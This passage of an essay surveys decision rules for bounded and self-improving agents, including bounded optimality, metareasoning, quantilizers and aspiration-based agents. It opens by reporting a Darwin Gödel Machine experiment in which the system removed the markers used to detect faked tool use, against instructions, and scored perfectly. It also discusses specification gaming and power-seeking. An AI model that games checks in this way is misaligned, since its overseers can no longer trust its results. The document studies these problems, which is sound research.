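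A program may also raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an experiment in which researchers asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to use software tools. In some cases, the system removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect the pretence, despite an instruction not to. One version that did this received a perfect score, so a meliorizer that relied on the score would have accepted it.

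Sometimes a score gives too little information to guide any rule. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) found that self-modification did not meaningfully improve results on the difficult game NetHack, where the language model was too weak to generate useful feedback.

The tests also leave out much of what makes it hard for a bounded agent to decide when to stop. Benchmark scores do not account for the resources used to find the agent, and one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers can also restart a test and return to any agent in the archive, so a bad modification uses computing time but does no lasting damage. In the asteroid case, an agent that sends its only rocket on the wrong mission cannot try again.

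Judging an agent by its descendants makes the search less short-sighted, but the descendants' scores come from the same benchmark. If a line of agents became better at deceiving the scoring program, its clade score would rise too.

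## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

Unlike the benchmark experiments, an older line of research counts an agent's computing in its score. It suggests that the choice between maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing is badly posed, and that a designer should look for the program that gets the best results on the agent's limited machine. That program may follow any of the three rules or none of them, depending on the machine and the problems it faces. In the six-plan example, either increasing the penalty for each evaluation or reversing the order of the plans changed which rule did best.

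### Type II rationality and metareasoning

The statistician I. J. Good took a first step in this direction in 1971. He called ordinary maximizing type I rationality and contrasted it with type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A type II chess player with one minute per move aims for the line of thought that leads to the best move it can find in that time, even if the board offers a better one.

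Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, applies this idea by treating each computation as an action. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the value lost by deliberating. Suppose an agent has a plan worth 60 and knows of another that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90. Without further thought, it should keep the first plan, since the second is worth 55 on average. If it evaluates the second plan, it gets 90 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 75. The evaluation improves the decision by 15 on average, so it is worth making if deliberating loses 5 but not if it loses 20.

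Looking only one computation ahead can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the agent has a plan worth 40, and another plan is worth 100 if two independent conditions hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding, and each check subtracts 6 from the agent's total. A single check improves the decision by only 5 on average, less than the 6 it subtracts, so it seems not worth making. But an agent that checks the first condition, and then the second if the first holds, ends up with 46 on average instead of 40. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes a central theme of the research since Russell and Wefald (1991) as this difference between a computation's immediate value and the value of the later computations it makes possible.

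Researchers have also assumed that a computation can never hurt, apart from using time and resources, because the agent can ignore the result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents that use language models. Such an agent has to consider whether more thinking will make its decision worse, as well as whether it has the time and resources to think more.

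### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argued that type II rationality asks for too much. Finding the best deliberation for each decision takes computing too, and is often harder than the decision itself. They proposed optimizing the program instead, since a program generates all of an agent's computations and actions, and is the part a designer controls. Their definition of the best program is:

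l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in one of those environments, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest V, called l_opt. An agent that runs l_opt is bounded-optimal. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

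In tournament chess, for example, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but run out of time. A perfectly rational player would never run out of time, but no real computer can play that way. Bounded optimality compares only programs that the machine can run, so at least one program always meets the standard. The best program need not contain a utility function or calculate expected utilities, because V measures its results from outside the program.

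The best program also depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knew the whole list in the six-plan example could write a program that adopts the fifth plan without evaluating any. It would net 90, more than any of the three rules would. When there is only one known problem, the best program can contain the answer. A general method of choosing becomes useful when the program has to handle many problems that the designer cannot solve in advance.

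### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their approach with a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has to act when the next letter arrives, and it does not know when that will be. It has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can run them one after another, then use the answer from the most accurate one that has finished.

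Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and reads 50 percent of zip codes correctly, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and reads 90 percent correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Calculation | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 0.9 | 36% |
| Quick network, then slow | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 48% |

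In the last row, the next letter has a 60 percent chance of arriving after the quick network finishes but before the slow one does, and a 20 percent chance of arriving after both finish. The best program runs both networks. It works much like meliorizing, since the machine keeps one answer until a more reliable network provides another. If the machine knew that it had exactly 7 seconds, the best program would run only the slow network.

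With 40 networks, there are about a trillion possible programs, even counting only those that run the networks in order of accuracy. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best program without examining each one. Its running time grows with n²L, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. In their simulation, the networks take from 1 to 40 seconds to run, so n²L is about 1.3 million. When letters arrived at around six per minute, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

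The sorter's designer does all of this optimizing by running the algorithm once. The sorter then follows a fixed list of networks for every letter.

### When satisficing is the best program

A similar calculation can produce a satisficer. Suppose an agent evaluates options one at a time, at a cost of 0.02 each, and can go back to any option it has seen. Each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If the best so far is worth v, the next option has a chance of 1 − v of being better, and it will be better by (1 − v)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more evaluation is therefore:

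(1 − v)² / 2

This exceeds 0.02 as long as v is below 0.8. Planning further ahead does not change the answer, because the best option so far never gets worse and each later evaluation can only be worth less. The best program is therefore to take the first option worth at least 0.8. In general, if each evaluation reduces the agent's net value by c, the best threshold is 1 − √(2c). It rises to 0.9 when c is 0.005 and falls to 0.6 when c is 0.08.

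With a threshold of 0.8, the agent evaluates five options on average and accepts one with an average value of 0.9, for a net 0.8. An agent that always evaluated a fixed number of options would net at most 0.74, by evaluating six. If it evaluated fifty, it would net slightly less than zero.

The winning program compares each option with a fixed number and contains no probabilities. The designer used probabilities to choose that number, which the satisficing rule doesn't specify. A threshold alone would also allow a program to swap an option it has found for a worse gamble, but the winning program doesn't do this because the swap would lower its score.

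Simon's house seller had to lower the lowest acceptable price as the last day approached, because the seller could not return to earlier offers. An agent that can return to earlier options needs only one threshold. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports a similar result by Hammar and colleagues (2026), who treated repeatedly refining an answer as a stopping problem and found a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain.

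### A constant factor of extra speed

Exactly optimal programs are hard to find, and a small change in the machine can change which one is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It resembles the usual practice in computer science of ignoring constant factors when comparing algorithms. A program l meets the standard if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀:

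V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, n measures the complexity of the environment, and V* is a program's worst result in any environment of that complexity. Once the environment is complex enough, l on the faster machine does at least as well as any other program on the original machine, and the same k must work for every program l is compared with.

This looser standard allows a single program to handle unknown deadlines by running the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeping the best answer found so far. To match a program that has t seconds, it must finish the run for the first deadline on this list that is at least t. When t is more than a second, that deadline is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as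 fast is enough.

In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, the best program on the original machine scores 0.25. The doubling program scores about 0.55 on a machine four times as fast. Much of this gain comes from the faster machine, on which the best program would score about 0.58.

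If each second of thinking lowers the value of the answer and there is no deadline, the doubling program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian supply an aspiration level, and the program stops at the first answer that meets it. Someone who knows how much value each second loses has to set that level.

Whether a constant factor is acceptable depends on the situation. The owner of a mail sorter may be able to buy a faster chip to compensate, but an agent with one hour to stop an asteroid cannot use a program that needs four.

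### A price on departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe limited computing without specifying a machine or its programs. They start with a default distribution p₀, which gives the probability that the agent would choose each option without deliberating. Deliberation changes this to a new distribution p, and the agent pays more the further p departs from p₀. The best p maximizes:

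Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and 1/β is the price per unit of it. The solution is:

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent favours options with high utility, but it is also more likely to choose options that were likely by default.

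Suppose an agent has a familiar plan worth 1, which it chooses 90 percent of the time by default, and an unfamiliar plan worth 3.

| Price (1/β) | Chance of choosing the plan worth 3 |
|---|---|
| Approaching infinity | 10% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |
| Approaching zero | 100% |

The agent becomes a perfect maximizer as the penalty per unit of information approaches zero, and keeps its default behaviour as the penalty approaches infinity. When the penalty is 1 per unit, the mixed choice is worth 1.49 after the penalty is subtracted, compared with 1.2 for the default and 0.70 for always choosing the better plan.

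An agent cannot easily apply this formula directly, because calculating Z requires the utility of every option. Ortega and Braun instead connect the rule to random search, which is like drawing numbered balls from an urn, replacing each one and keeping track of the highest number so far. Each extra draw raises the expected highest number, but by less than the one before. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

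They prove that the choice rule and the best of β random samples give nearly the same probabilities once β is large. But when β is that large, both methods pick the best option almost every time, so we learn little from the theorem about an agent that can draw only a few samples.

The amount of information a choice requires also often fails to reflect computing time. Picking the right code for a lock from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information, whether the agent reads the code from a note or tries half a million codes. Ortega and Braun left the connection with running time and memory to future work.

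### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use the idea of bounded optimality to study the human mind. They ask which mental shortcut, or heuristic, a person's brain should use in a given kind of situation. The best heuristic h maximizes:

E[u(result)] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that h uses]

The comparison covers only heuristics that the brain can carry out. A psychologist can therefore propose a set of basic mental operations, calculate the best heuristic for a task and test whether people behave that way. Lieder and Griffiths cite one success by Caplin and colleagues (2011), who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for some problems in which gathering information takes time or effort.

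People do not always match the calculated optimum. For instance, when they judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they tend to gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy justifies. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people are not perfectly resource-rational, and assume resource rationality mainly to generate hypotheses.

They also don't suggest that people solve the equation for every decision. They think evolution, learning and childhood development have already produced good heuristics for most situations, so a person can follow a simple rule without working out why it is good.

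### Who finds the best program?

Choosing the best program is an even larger problem than choosing the best action. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the size Russell and Subramanian consider for chess, can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, compared with 121 for Shannon's estimate of the number of possible chess games, 10¹²⁰.

Choosing the best program brings back the regress that a maximizer faces when choosing which plans to consider. In an example from the philosopher David Thorstad, someone deciding how much to save for retirement can first decide how to think about the question, and before that how to choose a way of thinking, and so on.

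The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that an agent with limited time cannot finish this process. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) restates his argument, every level of deliberation takes at least some minimum time, even if each is simpler than the last. An agent with 10 seconds can complete at most 100 levels if each takes at least a tenth of a second. It eventually has to use a method it has not deliberated about.

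The philosopher Jon Elster suggested satisficing as the way to stop. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level, a search order and a way to adjust its aspirations, and that people often deliberate about all of these. Other theorists have tried to solve the infinite series at once by finding its limit. Even where such a limit exists, Thorstad doubts that it resembles any problem a bounded agent faces.

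The mail sorter avoids the regress because an outside engineer with more time and computing power chooses its program. The engineer's work is worthwhile because the machine will use the program on millions of letters. The engineer is also a bounded agent, but needs only a good enough method for this one design problem.

Lieder and Griffiths give evolution a similar role, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this only moves the difficulty from the agent to evolution. They prove that finding a resource-rational mind suited to its environment is itself an intractable problem, and so is finding a suitable mind made up of simple heuristics. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that evolution would need astronomical resources to guarantee even a minimal level of rationality.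 These results concern guarantees that hold in every case, so evolution may still find good heuristics in many environments, but nobody can assume that it has found the best ones.

An agent that must redesign itself gets little help from an outside designer, because it has to do the designer's job with its own limited computing. The original designer could choose the rule the agent uses to judge rewrites, but would then have to decide whether that rule should be maximizing, satisficing, meliorizing or something else.

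**Approximation by learning.** An agent can also improve its program through experience without ever finding the best one. Russell and Subramanian show how this could work for machines like the mail sorter. Suppose that each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and that each estimate of a procedure's quality is within δ of the truth. The program that looks best according to those estimates then falls short of the truly best program by at most:

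ε + 2δ

If ε is 0.03 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05. δ counts twice because the designer may overestimate the chosen program and underestimate a better one. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and the number of training examples needed grows as ε and δ shrink.

This is more useful to an agent that redesigns itself, because such an agent can test modified versions of itself and keep the good ones, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But the theorem assumes that future problems resemble past ones and that the learning algorithm is outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian noted that what an agent learns may change the problems it meets later, and that little was known about such cases. They also expected that a learning agent whose program was too small might never settle on one best design, and would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

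*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty. It compares an agent's complete possible futures, including the computing the agent spends choosing what to build and keep. As with Schmidhuber's target theorem, the agent still has to estimate what its future computing will achieve.

Ortega and Braun avoid an endless regress of decisions by imagining an agent that cannot reason about its own limits. It samples options at random until its resources run out, and an outside observer calculates how well it has done. This approach doesn't cover an agent that must decide whether to install a new search procedure, because that agent has to reason about its limits.

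### Judging acts and deliberation separately

Thorstad's own answer to the regress comes from a second paradox. Satisficing may be a sensible way to book a hotel, but it can lead to a poor booking. A traveller who insists on staying within five miles of a conference might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely adequate one for nearly $150. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the effort.

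Simon avoided this paradox by calling behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, if satisficing was the right method, booking the worse room was rational too. Thorstad thinks this hides real mistakes. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the correct answer is 5 cents. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so leaving some unchecked may be a sensible policy. But 10 cents is still wrong, and betting money on it would be a bad decision.

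Thorstad therefore applies a maximizing standard to each level separately. A booking is rational if no other available booking has a higher expected utility, and a method of deliberating is rational if no other available method does, counting the time and effort of using it. So the traveller can deliberate rationally and still book the wrong room.

On this view, the regress is much less serious. Choosing a room and choosing a method are separate problems, and each can have a best solution even if nobody solves the problems above it. People may face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberately act on anything higher. At a very high level, the best choice may be not to deliberate.

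This explains how an agent's method can be the best one available even if the agent has not proved that it is, but not how the agent can find that method. This gap matters most for an agent that redesigns itself, because when it builds a successor it is also choosing how to deliberate from then on.

Suppose such an agent runs out of time while comparing chess programs and builds the best one it has found. If a better design was available, Thorstad's standard implies that the agent built the wrong program, even if it used its time as well as possible. To rule out a better design beforehand, the agent would need an upper limit on the value of every alternative, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object to maximizing because it requires such limits.

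## Rules that limit optimization on purpose

Limited computing power is one reason to give up maximizing. Another is that the utility function people give an agent may leave out something they care about, so maximizing it can be dangerous even with unlimited computing power. Faster hardware eases the computing problem but makes the omission more dangerous, because a stronger search is more likely to find options that score well only because of it.

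Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists cases in which programs met their stated objective in ways their designers didn't intend. One program, trained to play a boat-racing game, raised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Researchers studying mild optimization look for agents that pursue a goal without going to such extremes, ideally with a setting for how hard they optimize.

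### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best-known design, the quantilizer, in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. If q is 1, it follows the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it picks the best action that the distribution includes.

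Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the top fraction get probability 0. Those in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's base probability by q to make the total 1. An action on the boundary gets no more than this, so for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

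Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful, or how.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, with expected utilities from 1 to 100, and q is 0.1. The quantilizer picks each of the top ten actions with probability 1/10, ten times the base probability of 1/100. If the action worth 100 also causes hidden harm of 200, the expected harm is 2 under the base distribution and 20 for the quantilizer, which is the limit. A maximizer would always take that action and cause harm of 200. If the harmful action ranked below the top ten, the quantilizer would never take it.

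| q | Actions in the top fraction | Average utility as the agent measures it | Expected hidden harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 2 | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75.5 | 4 | 71.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95.5 | 20 | 75.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The setting q gives the designer the adjustable strength called for on Arbital, but it is hard to set well. Demski and Garrabrant warn that increasing the strength will seem to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the measured utility rises with each row, while the net result rises and then collapses, so a designer who cannot see the harm would have no warning.

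Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. To guarantee that limit for every possible pattern of harm, a rule must give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

### What the base distribution has to provide

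The limit is relative to the base distribution, so it protects only if disasters are rare in that distribution. If people who attempt a task cause a disaster one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most one time in 100,000. If people cause one in every five attempts, the limit works out to 2, which offers no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

The base distribution must also make good actions common enough. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the actions people would try solves a hard problem. A 0.1-quantilizer would solve it 1 percent of the time and otherwise do something useless from the top tenth. With q lowered to 0.001, it would solve the problem every time but could do up to 1,000 times as much harm as the base distribution. The protection is therefore weakest for tasks that people rarely manage.

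The derivation assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only be harmful. Carey examines what happens if actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose that among 100 equally likely actions, 90 have a hidden benefit of 10 and 10 have a hidden harm of 90. These cancel, so the base distribution has no hidden harm on average. But if the ten harmful actions rank highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes one of them and loses 90. MIRI reports a similar result from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

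In *When to use quantilization*, Carey found that when hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximizing or copying the base distribution offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. When both can be unlimited, only copying offers any guarantee. He argues that a fully general, autonomous task should be modeled as this last case, because even ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future. He leaves open whether some important but narrower tasks meet Taylor's assumption.

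A quantilizer does little to prevent power-seeking if its designer, lacking a trusted distribution, treats all options as equally likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes such quantilizers, among other decision rules, for a tendency to seek power. If 90 of 100 possible outcomes require the agent to gain control of some resource first, then for most ways of ranking the outcomes, most of the top ten will require it too, and an agent that picks at random from those ten will probably still seek control. A base distribution of human actions helps only because people seldom take the dangerous options.

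### Many choices in a row

The limit can also fail when an agent makes many separate choices. Suppose that three trades on successive days would together crash a stock market, and that the base distribution independently gives each trade a probability of 1/100, so all three occur with a probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day may make each trade with probability 1/10 and all three with probability one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the base probability instead of ten times. In general, n choices can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by (1/q)ⁿ. The original limit of 1/q still holds if each choice does separate harm and the harms add up.

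The agent could instead sample complete plans and pick one from the top tenth. The limit of ten would then apply to the whole plan, but the agent would gain much less. Suppose it makes 100 choices, and under the base distribution each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The base distribution then yields an average total of 50. Picking from the top tenth at each choice raises this to 95, while picking from the top tenth of complete plans raises it only to about 55, because the good and bad choices within a random plan mostly cancel out.

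### Building and testing quantilizers

An agent can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer simply by drawing ten actions from the base distribution and taking the best. It can take an action only if it has drawn it, so the probability of each action is at most ten times its base probability, and the same limit on harm applies. This needs only ten evaluations, which suits a bounded agent, but a selection as strong as q = 0.000001 would need about a million. Even if evaluations took no computation, a designer worried about hidden harm would still want to keep the number of draws small.

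Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, proposes drawing a quantilizer's actions from a generative model, a program trained to produce outputs like its training data. He concludes that quantilizing takes a lot of resources for the advantage it brings, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer at all. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

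Carey did test approximations. He gave programs a flawed reward in three simulated environments and then measured how well they did at the real task:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the reward was for being far to the right. The maximizing program stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel as far as it can without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. The maximizing program leaned forward and fell over.
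- In Video Pinball, the program should score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward was just the score. The maximizing program trapped the ball.

The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations that ranked highest by the flawed reward. They did better at the real task than the maximizing programs in all three environments. But only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than a program that imitated all the demonstrations, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that program in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theory provided a guarantee only in Video Pinball. The tests support the case against maximizing a flawed reward, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to plain imitation.

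### Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

A satisficer may build a maximizer because that is a reliable way to meet its threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this because maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution assigns a probability of one in a million to building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer will build one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

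This protection comes from the rarity of the action, not from any tendency of the agent to keep its own rule. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilization tiles, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve the rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. Suppose the base distribution includes two actions, building another quantilizer and building a maximizer with the same utility function. If computing uses no resources, the maximizer has at least as high an expected utility, so it ranks above the cutoff whenever the quantilizer does. Quantilizing can therefore be reflectively consistent, but it is reflectively stable only if the base distribution excludes every other kind of successor. That would be difficult for an agent that writes software, because human programmers build optimizing programs all the time.

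### Armstrong's two-sided bounds

Armstrong tried to stop a satisficer from becoming a maximizer by adding an upper bound, so that the agent must keep the expected value of U between two limits. Such an agent will not generally turn itself into a maximizer of U, which could push the expected value above the upper limit, or into a minimizer, which could push it below the lower one.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, he generalizes the idea to agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. An ordinary satisficer fits the same formula with an f that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and never falls, so a policy with a higher expected U is always at least as acceptable. This no longer holds once f falls somewhere. An agent that maximized E[f(U)] instead would be an ordinary maximizer, like the agent with a capped utility function.

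In Armstrong's example, f is 1 if expected utility lies between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. Three actions yield 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it does not randomize, it has eight possible policies, including these:

| Choice between 0 and 5 | Choice between 5 and 10 | Choice between 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
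| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

Only the first two policies yield values in the required range, and the two missing from the table yield 3.3 and 6.7. Under the first policy, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices form a cycle, like those of Gustafsson's job candidate, so no utility function can produce them. Armstrong uses the example to show that an agent can have a coherent aim without behaving like a maximizer of any utility function over the three actions.

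This agent does not need to rewrite itself. It can wait to see which action disappears, take 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions yield 0, 4 and 11, waiting may leave it with only 0 and 4, and no mixture of those averages more than 4. Before it knows which action will disappear, it can still adopt a policy that averages 5, so it has a reason to bind itself in advance instead of applying its criterion later.

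These agents may also avoid information. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 5, and a video tape would reveal whether the true value is 0 or 10. Watching the tape would move the expectation out of the range, so an agent that cannot first rewrite itself does better by not watching. Armstrong adds that if the expectation is already too low, the agent might have an unreliable witness watch the tape and describe it vaguely, because a vague report is more likely than the tape itself to move the expectation into the range.

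Two-sided bounds do not exclude extreme plans either. Like a satisficer, the agent may accept a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, as long as the average falls between the limits. Armstrong concedes that such an agent can mix an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency, and that in this respect it is no better than a satisficer. A commenter on the post suggested also limiting the variance, which would rule out such gambles, but the agent could still gather enormous resources to make sure its total falls between the limits.

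The design does poorly as a fourth rule. A bounded agent can check whether an estimate falls between two limits, but the rule permits at least as much waste as satisficing does. A designer can lower the limits to ask for less, but that does not control how extreme the agent's methods are. Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to turn quickly into something else, though not usually into a maximizer of U.

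### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues remove the utility function. Their agent receives a metric and an aspiration, which is a target for the metric's expected total. The metric could be the number of apples in a house or the average temperature of the Earth, and a higher value isn't necessarily better.

An agent can hit any achievable target in a crude way. If it could end up with anything from 0 to 6 apples and the target is 2.5, it can maximize the number with probability 5/12 and minimize it with probability 7/12. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) points out how bad this could be. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The researchers therefore designed an algorithm that can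 use moderate actions instead:

1. For each action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still achieve after taking it.
2. Give each action its own target, as close to the current target as this range allows.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and another whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
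5. In the state that follows, set the new target at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

In their example, a household robot wants 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy three or six. If it walks, it will certainly arrive, so it can average anywhere from 3 to 6 apples. Public transport gets it there two times out of three, so it can average from 2 to 4. If it stays at home, it gets none. The robot could walk with probability 5/6 and buy three apples, and otherwise stay at home. Or it could take public transport. Since 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, its new target if it arrives lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It then buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it arrives two-thirds of the time, it gets 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

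The expected total provably equals the target if the agent predicts the probabilities correctly, never returns to an earlier state, and starts with an achievable target. The proof works backward from the end of the task. At each step, the new targets average out to the old one because each keeps the same relative position in its range. This guarantee about averages is useful to a household that shops every week, since shortages and surpluses cancel out over time, but much less useful for a task the agent performs only once.

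*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to intervals and to several metrics at once. A target could be ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, or at least a 95 percent chance of success with at most a 1 percent chance of damage. With a single metric, the agent starts with an interval such as 2 to 3 apples. It shifts the interval to fit the range of each candidate action, shrinking it if it is too wide, and does the same when it reaches a new state. This gives the agent an achievable interval at every step and keeps the expected total inside the original interval.

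An agent that only has to reach an interval can usually do it in many ways, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. The agent can prefer actions that keep the variance low, stay close to familiar behavior, or avoid states from which it could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against maximizing these safety scores too, and suggest choosing actions at random with a bias toward safer ones. The designer can adjust how strongly the agent optimizes by changing the target, how fast the interval shrinks, and this bias.

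The design does little to reduce how much the agent has to compute. With one metric, the agent must work out how to maximize the total and how to minimize it before it acts, so it faces the bounded agent's original problem twice. It then uses the results only to keep its targets achievable. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which is manageable for a shopping trip but not for chess. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches a way to handle more complex problems by splitting a task into levels of subtasks.

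Tests so far have mostly concerned how much computation the algorithm needs. With several metrics, it needs a small set of reference policies whose results surround the target. Dima and colleagues searched for such sets in randomly generated environments, and the number of attempts seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of metrics. They also report preliminary signs that an agent with one metric can learn the quantities it needs from experience. The experiments do not test whether the agents avoid harmful side effects, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do, because it covers only the metrics in the target and does not limit hidden harm as the quantilizer does.

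Under the theorem's assumptions, an aspiration-based agent can approve a successor of its own kind, because that successor will meet any achievable target it inherits. But the agent can equally approve any other successor with the right expected total, including one that tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to maximize or minimize. The rule is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Heitzig's group set aside the question of how to stop an agent from causing others to maximize. The theorem also allows waste, because it permits extreme actions that average out, and only the added safety criteria discourage them.

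### Work in 2025 and 2026

Heitzig's later work returns to an objective function. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot with no external reward estimates how well each person could achieve a wide range of possible goals and combines these estimates into a measure of human power. It maximizes this measure softly, favoring actions that score higher without always taking the highest. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out how the measure should combine different goals, people and times. The robot doesn't need to know what people currently want, but it does need a model of how they would act on each goal. An error in that model or in the measure can still mislead it, although soft maximization reduces the effect.

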